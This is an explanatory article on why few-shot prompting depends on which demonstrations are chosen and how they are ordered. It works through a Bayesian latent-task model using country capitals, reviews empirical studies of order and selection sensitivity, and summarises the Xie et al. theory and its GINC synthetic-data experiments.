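# Demonstrations as evidence about a latent task: why few-shot prompting depends on which examples are shown and in what order

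## Few-shot prompting and the idea of a hidden task

Few-shot prompting is a way of getting a language model to perform a task by placing a handful of solved examples in front of an unsolved one. A very short prompt of this kind looks like this:

```
France: Paris
Turkey: Ankara
Australia:
```

A capable model will continue with "Canberra", although the prompt never uses the word "capital" and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, have not changed. Each solved example is a *demonstration*, and the unsolved input at the end is the *query*. *In-context learning* is the broader term for any improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the content of the prompt rather than from training.

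Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) point out in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* that most of what people put into prompts today is instructions, files and earlier conversation, which describe a task more than they demonstrate it. Demonstrations are still in use, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for people who build on the company's Claude models, recommends a few well-chosen examples for accuracy and consistency. But a model's accuracy changes when you replace the demonstrations with other, equally correct ones, and even when you only change their order.

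One influential explanation of why few-shot prompting works is that the demonstrations are evidence about a task the prompt doesn't name, much as symptoms are evidence about a disease. This explains fairly well some of the ways that results depend on which examples are shown and in what order, but the others count against it.

### What the model learned to do

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In their example, the network is given "so long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". During training, the network makes a prediction like this at every position in a very large body of text, and an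 algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Training reduces the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word. If "all" comes next in the example, its probability of 0.44 gives a log loss of 0.82 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

A model learns a lot about the world from this kind of prediction. Knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it give a high probability to "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". This explains how a model could have the capital of Australia stored in its weights, but not why three lines of place names bring out that fact rather than Australia's largest city, its currency or the name of another country.

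Few-shot prompting worked before models were given the further training they get today on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed it in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that was trained only to predict text. They compared a *zero-shot* condition, with an instruction and no demonstrations, to a *one-shot* condition with a single demonstration and a *few-shot* condition with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On WebQuestions, another question set, it rose from 14.4% to 25.3% and 41.5%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions material, or the style of its answers, was less familiar to GPT-3, in which case the demonstrations would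 have had more to add.

Their most instructive case is a test called LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates to a plain language model that only one word is missing, so it spreads probability over longer continuations that would also be good English. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises with the answer after an arrow. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with several such demonstrations, 72.5% with one, and 76.2% with none. They guessed that one demonstration did worse than none because a model needs several examples to recognize the pattern. The zero-shot prompts had a different format, which may account for some of the difference in scores. Still, the demonstrations added no facts about the missing words, only information about what sort of answer to give.

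Jurafsky and Martin similarly suggest that demonstrations in general seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format, and less by supplying right answers to particular questions.

### Why this is puzzling, and a proposal

GPT-3 can learn from examples in its prompt even though nobody trained it to, and a Stanford AI Lab blog post singled out this mismatch as the mystery. Few-shot prompts are also unlike ordinary text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that runs "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". An ordinary biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". A model fitted to ordinary text should therefore assign the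 whole sequence a low probability, and it is not obvious why it would complete the sequence sensibly.

Xie and colleagues proposed that few-shot ability is a by-product of training on coherent documents. The tenth line of a page of short biographies, for example, is much easier to predict for a model that has inferred from the first nine what kind of page it is, so training on prediction rewards that inference. They called the unobserved property being inferred a latent concept; when it governs how outputs follow from inputs, it is a *latent task*. On this account, a model given a few-shot prompt infers the task that the demonstrations share and uses it to answer the query. Xie and colleagues called this implicit Bayesian inference, and proved that it can succeed in a simplified setting despite the unnatural transitions between examples.

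Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that some kind of in-context learning will arise from any training text in which earlier context helps to predict what comes later. Working out what a pronoun refers to is a simple case. Few-shot prompting is a narrow case in which the helpful context is a series of parallel input-output pairs. If they are right, the ability to learn from such prompts is less surprising than it first appeared, but it remains unclear what a model does with the pairs.

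The inference is implicit: training builds in a rule for going from prompts to predictions, and the model reuses that rule on every new prompt. The network is not thought to hold a written list of tasks and work through a formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, calls this "amortized" inference. The Bayesian claim is that the rule's predictions come close to those of an explicit Bayesian calculation. Because this claim is about behaviour, one can test it without examining the network's internals. It fits some behaviour better than other behaviour. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, connect it with "skill recognition", in which the model selects a skill it encountered in training, and distinguish this from learning a new skill from the prompt.

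### The sums, with two tasks

Suppose the task must be either to name a country's capital or to name its largest city. Before any demonstration, the capital task has probability 0.6 and the largest-city task 0.4. These probabilities are the *prior*. We can think of them as reflecting how often lists of capitals and lists of largest cities appear in the training text.

Text contains mistakes, so neither task always produces its right answer. Suppose that, for each country, each task gives its right answer with probability 0.9 and each of two wrong cities with probability 0.05. The *likelihood* of a task is the probability of a demonstration if that task is the right one. Both tasks take countries as inputs, so in this example only the cities can be evidence for one task over the other.

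The demonstration "France: Paris" has a likelihood of 0.9 under both tasks, because Paris is both the capital of France and its largest city. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and dividing 0.54 by their total of 0.90 gives 0.6. This updated probability is called the *posterior*, and here it equals the prior. "France: Paris" is a correct demonstration of the capital task, but it doesn't help distinguish between these two tasks.

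"Turkey: Ankara" does distinguish the two tasks, because Turkey's largest city is Istanbul. Its likelihood is 0.9 under the capital task and 0.05 under the largest-city task. Starting from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.54 and 0.02, and the posterior for the capital task rises to 0.54/0.56, or about 0.96.

What a user sees is an answer and not a posterior over tasks. For the query "Australia", the capital task favours Canberra and the largest-city task favours Sydney. The Bayesian prediction does not pick the likelier task and discard the other. It averages over both, weighting each by its posterior, and the result is the *posterior predictive*:

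P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, query) × P(task | demonstrations), summed over the tasks.

After "France: Paris" alone, the probability of "Canberra" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. After both demonstrations it is about 0.87, close to the ceiling of 0.9 that the capital task's own error rate imposes. Other pairs of demonstrations lead elsewhere:

| Demonstrations before "Australia:" | Posterior for the capital task | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" |
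|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| France: Paris | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| France: Paris, Turkey: Ankara | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| France: Paris, Turkey: Istanbul | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

The *KL divergence* is a standard measure of how much two tasks differ on a given input. It is the extra log loss expected from predicting with one task's distribution when the other's is correct. For Turkey, it is 2.46 nats if the capital task is correct and the predictions come from the largest-city task.

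Nguyen and colleagues include instructions in this scheme by modeling a description of the task as a prior. If the words "name the capital" raised the probability of the capital task from 0.6 to 0.95, the probability of "Canberra" would be 0.86 before any demonstrations, about the same as after the Paris and Ankara examples.

The example is simplified, since a real model has far more than two tasks to choose among. The Stanford researchers also stress that the inputs, the set of possible outputs and the format are all evidence about the task. For instance, a column of country names, each followed by a colon, already rules out judging whether film reviews are favourable.

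Ambiguous demonstrations like "France: Paris" do occur in practice. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) built prompts for turning English verbs into the past tense and included verbs such as "put" and "spread", whose past and present tenses look the same, so each of these examples fits past-tense formation and copying equally well. With seven ambiguous examples out of ten, Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, still got 95% of its answers right. The Bayesian calculation would predict this, because the ambiguous verbs leave the odds unchanged and the other three favor the past tense. With the likelihoods used above, those three would multiply the odds by 18 × 18 × 18, or 5,832. The result doesn't prove that the model does anything Bayesian, since choosing the task that fits every example would work as well. But it is evidence against a vote in which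 each example counts toward the simplest task it fits, because copying would have won seven to three.

Whether a demonstration is ambiguous depends on which other tasks it could demonstrate. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) sorts tasks into ambiguous and "normal" ones, and gives country to capital as an example of a normal task. That is reasonable if no competing task is being considered. But if the largest-city task has a prior of 0.4, many capitals become ambiguous examples because they are also their country's largest city. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) sensibly checks whether the demonstrations single out one concept before testing whether a model has recovered it.

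### Choice and order

Any account of few-shot prompting must explain why both the choice of demonstrations and their order matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured both effects on models of up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and tried each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.25 percentage points when they changed the set and held the ordering rule fixed, and 1.97 points when they only reordered the same demonstrations.

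The two-task example explains why the choice of examples matters. A user who wants capitals and writes "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" has made no mistake, but both pairs also fit "largest city", and the model answers "Canberra" for Australia with probability only 0.56. Replacing the Japan pair with "Turkey: Ankara" raises the probability to 0.87, because Ankara is not Turkey's largest city. This account also makes sense of Anthropic's advice to vary the examples so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns such as "largest city", which remains plausible until an example contradicts it.

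The example can't explain why order matters. If "Turkey: Ankara" comes first, the posterior for the capital task rises to 0.96 immediately, and "France: Paris" leaves it there. The intermediate posterior depends on the order, but the final one doesn't, because it depends only on a product for each task, 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486 for capitals and 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.018 for largest cities, and multiplication can be done in any order. Adding more tasks or demonstrations doesn't change this. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) allows for whole families of tasks, but for any one task the likelihood of the examples is still a product with one factor per example. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable when its probability is the same in every order, and these demonstrations are exchangeable by construction. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.87 with France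 first and 0.75 with Turkey first, no choice of prior can make this calculation match its predictions.

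## How much the choice and order of examples change a model's answers

A model that carried out the two-task calculation exactly would give "Canberra" the same probability whether France or Turkey came first. To measure how far real models depart from this, researchers write many prompts for one task, follow each with the same test questions, and record how much the results vary. *Order sensitivity* is the variation in results across prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders, and *selection sensitivity* is the variation across prompts with different demonstrations.

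Most studies measure this variation in accuracy, the share of test questions the model gets right. But if a new order corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same. Some researchers therefore count the answers that change, and a few look at the probabilities the model assigns to answers. Someone choosing a prompt mostly cares about accuracy, but the simple Bayesian account rules out any change in the probabilities when the examples are reordered.

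### Early results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that the model must label positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four labelled examples and tried every order of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. With one pair of demonstrations, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did. Accuracy still varied widely with sixteen demonstrations and, on some tasks, in larger models.

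Zhao et al. (2021) traced much of the variation in GPT-3's accuracy across different choices and orders of examples to biases in which answers the model prefers. It favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in the model's training text.

A preference for frequent labels can be consistent with Bayesian inference. If a statistician starts with a uniform prior over the share of reviews that are positive and then sees three positive examples out of four, their estimate of that share should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, whatever order the examples come in. But GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative when the prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative one. It also favoured recent answers on factual questions, repeating the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth's 16.1 points too often.

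The preference for common words looks more like a prior, but over answers rather than tasks. GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, a dataset with texts divided equally among fourteen topics.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that these biases mostly shift the model's probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, the model called far too many reviews positive, but its accuracy would have been 94% if it had answered "positive" only when the probability exceeded 0.68 instead of 0.5. Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates the shift by replacing the query with a meaningless input such as "N/A". After one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive and a 38.2% chance of being negative. The method divides each label's probability on a real query by its probability on "N/A" and picks the label with the larger result. A review that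 the model rates 60% positive is therefore labeled negative, because 0.60/0.618 is 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 is 1.05.

With four demonstrations, calibration raised the smaller model's mean accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. On AG News (sorting news stories by topic), it raised the mean accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 10.9 points to 1.3. But on TREC (classifying questions by type), the smaller model's standard deviation rose from 11.5 points to 13.2. Each of these figures covers five sets of examples in arbitrary orders, so they don't separate sensitivity to the choice of examples from sensitivity to their order.

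The success of such a crude correction suggests that the model can still tell positive reviews from negative ones under many bad prompts. In Bayesian terms, the model may have identified the right task but applied the wrong cutoff.

This can't explain all of the variation, however. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) applied the same calibration to every order of two-example prompts on a GPT-2 model. Accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely between orders.

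The main experiment in "Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them" fixed four SST-2 examples, two positive and two negative, and tested all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Larger models helped more on some tasks than on others. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

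They also found that a good order for one model may not be good for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion one. When they ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Good label patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives or alternating labels, did not transfer either. So a general rule such as "the last label wins" can't explain the whole order effect if it applies equally strongly in every model. It's also unlikely that the good orders simply present the task more clearly, since a clearer presentation should help more than one model.

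With the failing prompts, the model gave nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this pattern to find good orders without labelled test data. They had the model generate new inputs and label them under each candidate order, then preferred the orders whose predicted labels were most evenly spread. On SST-2, this raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for the best orders chosen with hindsight. The method suits a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but there is no reason to expect it to work as well when nearly all the reviews are positive.

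### Separating choice from order

The most striking of these early figures are gaps between the best and worst orders, and those gaps grow as more orders are tried. Among 24 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest typically lie almost four standard deviations apart. Recent studies more often report the standard deviation, so comparing a 39-point gap from 2021 with a 2-point standard deviation from 2025 doesn't show that models have become twenty times steadier.

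The experiment by Li and colleagues, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, gives a grid of accuracies for each model and dataset. If a(i, j) is the accuracy with set i in order j, then

order sensitivity = the average over sets i of the standard deviation of a(i, j) across orders j

selection sensitivity = the average over orders j of the standard deviation of a(i, j) across sets i.

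Overall, sensitivity averaged 1.97 points for order and 2.25 for selection, but it varied between models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, order sensitivity fell from 2.23 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.19 at 7 billion. But it was 2.77 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, higher than for the smaller models in its family, and 2.34 for GPT-5 nano. Li and colleagues divide selection sensitivity by order sensitivity and take a ratio near 1 to mean that the two matter equally. The ratio ranged from 0.85 for GPT-5 nano to 1.67 for Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google. It averaged 1.09 on classification and 1.46 on mathematics problems.

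I'd be wary of that reading.

 To put different sets in "the same order", the experimenters sort each set by a default rule and then apply the same shuffle to all of them. For mathematics problems the default is alphabetical, so one shuffle might mean "start with the fifth problem in the alphabet". The accuracy in each cell of the grid is then a sum of several parts:

a(i, j) = overall mean + effect of set i + effect of shuffle j + interaction of i and j + noise

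The interaction between choice and order, where an order works well for one set of examples but not another, adds equally to the variation across orders and the variation across sets. What Li and colleagues call selection sensitivity therefore reflects this interaction as well as the content of the examples.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, order sensitivity was 1.39 points and selection sensitivity was 2.20. A problem's place in the alphabet is unrelated to its content, so no shuffle should be good for every set, and the shuffle effect should be close to zero. If so, the effect of the set alone is about √(2.20² − 1.39²), or 1.7 points. On AG News, order sensitivity was 2.73 and selection sensitivity was 2.75. Because these are nearly equal, we can conclude only that the set effect and the shuffle effect are about the same size. Both could be large, or both could be zero,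 with the interaction and the noise producing all the variation.

The noise comes partly from having only 500 test questions. Every prompt faces the same 500, so a hard batch lowers all the scores together and does no harm to the comparison. But suppose that two orders are equally good in the long run and disagree about which questions they get right. If 10% of questions go from right to wrong or back between any two orders, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 1 point. For chance to produce the full 1.97 points, about 39% of questions would have to switch. Some of the measured spread is thus probably a real difference in quality between orders, and some of it is luck. For the Bayesian account this hardly matters, because an answer that switches when the demonstrations move is a problem for exchangeability even if accuracy stays the same. (Unless the model picks its answers at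 random, in which case some would switch between two runs of the same prompt.)

Li and colleagues also found that the best shuffle for GSM8K did no better than average on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. This is to be expected, since the shuffle rearranges positions in an alphabetical list regardless of which problems occupy them. The transfer test by Lu and colleagues, which kept the examples and changed the model, is more informative.

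Searching for a better order also shows how much order matters. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, repeatedly sampled orders, scored them on training data and shifted the sampling toward the better ones. With 32 demonstrations, one version of their search raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 79.2% to 86.8% on Subj, but only from 91.7% to 92.2% on a film-review task. Averaged over five tasks, the gain over a static baseline was 2.4 points with four demonstrations and 2.7 with 32.

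### Prompts with many examples

On the Bayesian account, the choice of examples should matter less as their number grows, because one ambiguous pair like "France: Paris" makes little difference among a thousand others. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found this pattern on classification tasks. They compared randomly chosen demonstrations with ones picked for sharing words with the query. On Banking-77, where the model sorts customers' messages into 77 categories, the picked demonstrations scored 51.5 points higher than the random ones when the model saw one demonstration, and 4.9 points higher when it saw 1,500.

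Order also mattered less with more demonstrations. On every classification dataset tested, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as large a share of answers as shuffling ten.

Random shuffles of a thousand examples all look rather alike, with the labels well mixed. When Bertsch and colleagues instead grouped the examples by label, a version of Llama 2 lost 25.7 points on a task with 151 labels and 1,169 demonstrations. The same sorting did little harm when there were few demonstrations. The model was therefore still sensitive to order with many demonstrations, though it performed well on the orders that random shuffling is likely to produce. An exact Bayesian learner that ignores order would have performed equally well on the sorted examples.

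*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tests Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. Methods for picking examples beat random choice by a statistically significant margin in fewer than 15% of comparisons, which is good evidence that careful selection rarely helps in long prompts. Sorting the examples by similarity to the query didn't help either. Average classification accuracy was 53.9% with a random order, and 53.4% and 53.9% with two sorted orders. The paper is sometimes cited as showing that order stops mattering in long prompts, but this experiment didn't measure order sensitivity, which is how much accuracy varies from one random order to the next.

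In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations that each included the reasoning as well as the answer, and ran the same demonstrations in five random orders. The standard deviation of accuracy across those orders stayed low on classification, but grew with the number of demonstrations on mathematics and on questions about detective stories.

They repeated the mathematics experiment with a fresh sample of examples, and there the growth was uneven:

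| Model and type of problem | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The entries are standard deviations in percentage points, and the last column uses 90 examples for geometry and 128 for number theory. Five orders are so few for estimating a standard deviation that even a doubling from one column to another could easily be chance, so no single row establishes much. Taken together, the rows do support the claim that order effects on these problems do not fade the way they do on classification.

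The source of the worked solutions mattered more than their number. With 32 geometry examples from the dataset, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 22.2%, with the standard deviation of 8.08 shown above. When Chung and colleagues instead used solutions the model had written itself, keeping only those with wrong answers, accuracy rose to 35.9% and the standard deviation fell to 1.13. They suggest that a model follows reasoning more easily when it resembles its own. If so, a demonstration's value depends on the model as well as the task it illustrates, and the two-task calculation does not account for this dependence on the model.

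*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, finds that longer reasoning in the demonstrations also generally improves scores on mathematics problems, though the effect varies by model.

### Moving the whole block

A prompt's author also has to decide where in the prompt to put the demonstrations. Chat models receive a system prompt, which holds general instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept a block of five demonstrations in a fixed order and placed it at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message. At the end of the user's message, the demonstrations come after the query.

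Cobbina and Zhou tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, scores were 18 to 21 points lower when the demonstrations came after the query than when they were in other positions. The other positions differed from one another by less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Early positions did best on average across all the tasks, but the MMLU results show only that demonstrations should come before the query. Even this does not always hold, since Llama 3 70B did much better on GSM8K with the demonstrations at the end. Cobbina and Zhou conclude that no position is best for every model and task, and they advise users to test placement for their own case.

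Moving the block of demonstrations doesn't change their order, so these results don't test exchangeability. They do show that a model's use of the evidence depends on the layout of the prompt, which the formula for the posterior predictive doesn't include.

### Newer and larger models

Much recent work on large models compares prompts with and without demonstrations. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four demonstrations typically improved GPT-5.2's text classification scores by 1% to 3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), three demonstrations changed GPT-5's accuracy at comparing research ideas by less than one point at each of three levels of reasoning effort. This is roughly what the Bayesian account predicts when the instructions already make the right task very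 probable.

The account explains less well why demonstrations sometimes make a model's answers worse. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about unrealistic situations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without demonstrations and between 88% and 98% of them correctly with demonstrations, depending on the rules of the imagined world. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that two examples raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 but lowered the score of the larger Llama 3.3 70B by 0.27.

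Order can still matter when the average benefit is small. Chung and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 with two constructed orders of the same worked solutions. Both kept similar problems near one another, but one moved between topics gradually and the other did so abruptly. With 16 geometry examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the gradual order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. With 128 examples, the gap shrank to 0.6 points in geometry but grew from 2.4 to 3.2 points in number theory.

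Averages can also hide order effects completely. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the gap in log-probability between two answers, in nats. Rearranging twelve demonstrations left the average gap unchanged, so the average showed no bias toward particular positions. But on half of the prompts the gap moved by more than a nat, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 2.7. In the capitals example, a drop of one nat would lower the probability of "Canberra" from 0.87 to 0.71.

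## The formal account: inferring a shared task from examples

In the capitals example, the likelihood of each demonstration under each task was stipulated. A language model has to learn those likelihoods from its training documents, few of which look like a few-shot prompt. Xie and colleagues built their theory around this mismatch. They describe an artificial world of documents in which one can work out what an ideal predictor would do with a prompt, and they prove that, under certain conditions, the predictor's top answer becomes correct as demonstrations are added.

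### How documents and prompts arise

Each document in this world starts with a random draw of a latent concept, θ, from a prior p(θ). A hidden Markov model then produces the text. This is a process that moves through a chain of unobserved states, with the chance of each next state depending only on the current one, and emits a visible token at every step. For a page of short biographies, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the tokens "Einstein", "German" and "physicist". The concept fixes the transition probabilities, so under one concept a nationality usually follows a name, and under another a date of birth does. The overall probability of a document is an average over concepts:

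p(document) = ∫ p(document | θ) p(θ) dθ

A prompt comes from a single concept, θ*. Each demonstration has k tokens; the last is the output and the rest are the input. To generate each demonstration, the process picks a new starting state and runs the hidden Markov model for θ* from there. A delimiter such as a line break separates the demonstrations, and the query comes at the end.

The transitions inside a demonstration are therefore ordinary under θ*, but the jumps between demonstrations, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", are unlikely. If each jump has a probability of one in a thousand, the nine jumps between ten demonstrations multiply the probability of the prompt by 10⁻²⁷. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the textbook result about posteriors settling on the truth, doesn't cover this case because it typically assumes independent observations from the same distribution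 as the statistician's model.

### Why the wrong concepts drop out

Suppose a model has fitted the document distribution exactly. Its prediction for the query is then the posterior predictive, as in the two-task example but with an integral in place of the sum:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

By Bayes' rule, p(θ | prompt) is proportional to p(θ) × p(prompt | θ). We can divide every concept's likelihood by that of the true concept, because this rescales all the weights equally. The weight on each concept becomes

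p(θ) × exp(n r_n(θ)), where r_n(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

and n is the number of demonstrations. So r_n is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. For the true concept it is always zero, and the weight stays at p(θ*). For a wrong concept, what matters is whether r_n settles at a negative number. If it settles at −0.4, the weight has shrunk by a factor of about 55 after ten demonstrations and by more than 10¹⁷ after a hundred. Once this has happened to every wrong concept, only the true one contributes to the average.

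The simplified case where the demonstrations are independent under every concept shows why r_n should be negative. In that case, r_n is an average of n terms, one per demonstration, and by the law of large numbers it approaches the expected value of a single term. If the demonstrations come from θ*, that value is minus the KL divergence between θ* and θ, so it is below zero unless the two concepts make identical predictions.

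In the document process, though, demonstrations are not quite independent. A line break shows that the process has reached a delimiter state, but there may be several such states, and what follows can depend on which one it is. An unnatural jump that is equally unlikely under every concept cancels out of the ratio, but one that is more likely under a wrong concept than under the right one favours the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues show that the likelihood still splits into one factor per demonstration, up to a bounded error in each. These errors don't average away, because every new demonstration adds another. The evidence in a demonstration therefore has to outweigh its error.

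### How long a demonstration must be

This requirement is the *distinguishability condition*. For every wrong concept θ,

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

KL_j is the expected divergence between the true process and θ in their predictions of the j-th token of a demonstration, given the tokens before it. The two error terms are

ε_start = log(1/c₈)

ε_delim = 2(log c₂ − log c₁) + (log c₄ − log c₃)

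The constants are bounds on various probabilities. The values in this table are made up, to show how the condition works:

| Constant | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | lowest probability, under the true concept, of moving from any state to a delimiter state | 0.05 |
| c₂ | highest such probability under a wrong concept | 0.1 |
| c₃, c₄ | lowest and highest probability that a document opens in a given delimiter state | 0.05, 0.1 |
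| c₈ | lowest probability, under the true concept, that a document opens in any given state | 0.02 |

The start error is log 50, or 3.91 nats, and the delimiter error is 3 log 2, or 2.08 nats, for a total of about 6.0. If each token carries 0.8 nats of evidence against the closest wrong concept, a demonstration needs at least eight tokens to satisfy the condition, since seven carry only 5.6 nats and eight carry 6.4. With eight-token demonstrations, the wrong concept's weight will in the long run shrink by a factor of at least 1.5 per demonstration.

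Seven-token demonstrations may well work too. The error terms are worst-case bounds, so a prompt that fails the condition merely loses the guarantee.

The sum on the left covers every token, including those in the input. If one concept generates film reviews and another generates news stories, the text of a review is evidence for the first concept even before a label appears. Longer demonstrations should therefore help, even when only the input is longer.

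Xie and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with short LAMBADA passages as queries. Five demonstrations of 200–300 characters gave 69.8% accuracy, and five of 500–600 characters gave 70.7%, although the longer ones resembled the queries less. Ten different short demonstrations gave 71.4%. Showing the original five short demonstrations twice gave 69.6%, so prompt length alone did not help. The improvements are in the predicted direction, but they are only one or two percentage points and could be due to chance.

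When some wrong concept fails the condition, the theory still gives a weaker guarantee. A concept that is hard to tell apart from the true one must make similar predictions, so confusing the two does limited harm. If the evidence over k tokens totals less than 6 nats, it averages less than about 6/(k − 1) nats over the tokens after the first. Xie and colleagues turn this into a limit on the extra error rate, assuming either that predictions change smoothly with the concept or that queries vary in length. They say the limit falls roughly as 1/k. But their conversion from KL divergence to error rate behaves like a square root near zero, so for long demonstrations the limit falls more like 1/√k. In the version with queries of varying length, the limit on extra error is 44 percentage points for 61-token demonstrations and 14 for 601-token demonstrations.

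### The GINC experiment

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues generated a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset), with 1,000 training documents of 10,240 tokens each. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, as in "Einstein" and "nationality", and a lookup table gives the token for each combination. The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next while the property changes, much as a biography gives several facts about one person. The dataset has five equally likely concepts, each of which is a set of transition probabilities between properties.

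The experiments used transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time. The prompts had up to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. The correct answer was always the most probable output under the true concept, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. In both types of network, accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations.

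Three variations show what in-context learning depended on. When the training documents all came from one concept, additional demonstrations didn't help, which makes sense if their role is to reduce uncertainty about the concept. When the documents had random transitions, in-context learning failed even though the network had seen every possible pair of adjacent tokens, so exposure to unusual transitions isn't enough for a network to handle them. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training.

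GINC also reproduces some problems seen in real models. Reordering four demonstrations could change accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In a version with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout interferes at first. This might also explain why GPT-3 does worse on LAMBADA with one demonstration than with none, though they didn't test it directly.

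The networks had to infer the current hidden state as well as the concept. A larger vocabulary makes the state easier to infer, because fewer states share a token. Given 64 ten-token demonstrations, the four-layer transformer scored 60.2% with a vocabulary of 50 and 92.8% with a vocabulary of 150. So a low score on GINC doesn't necessarily mean that a network has misidentified the task.

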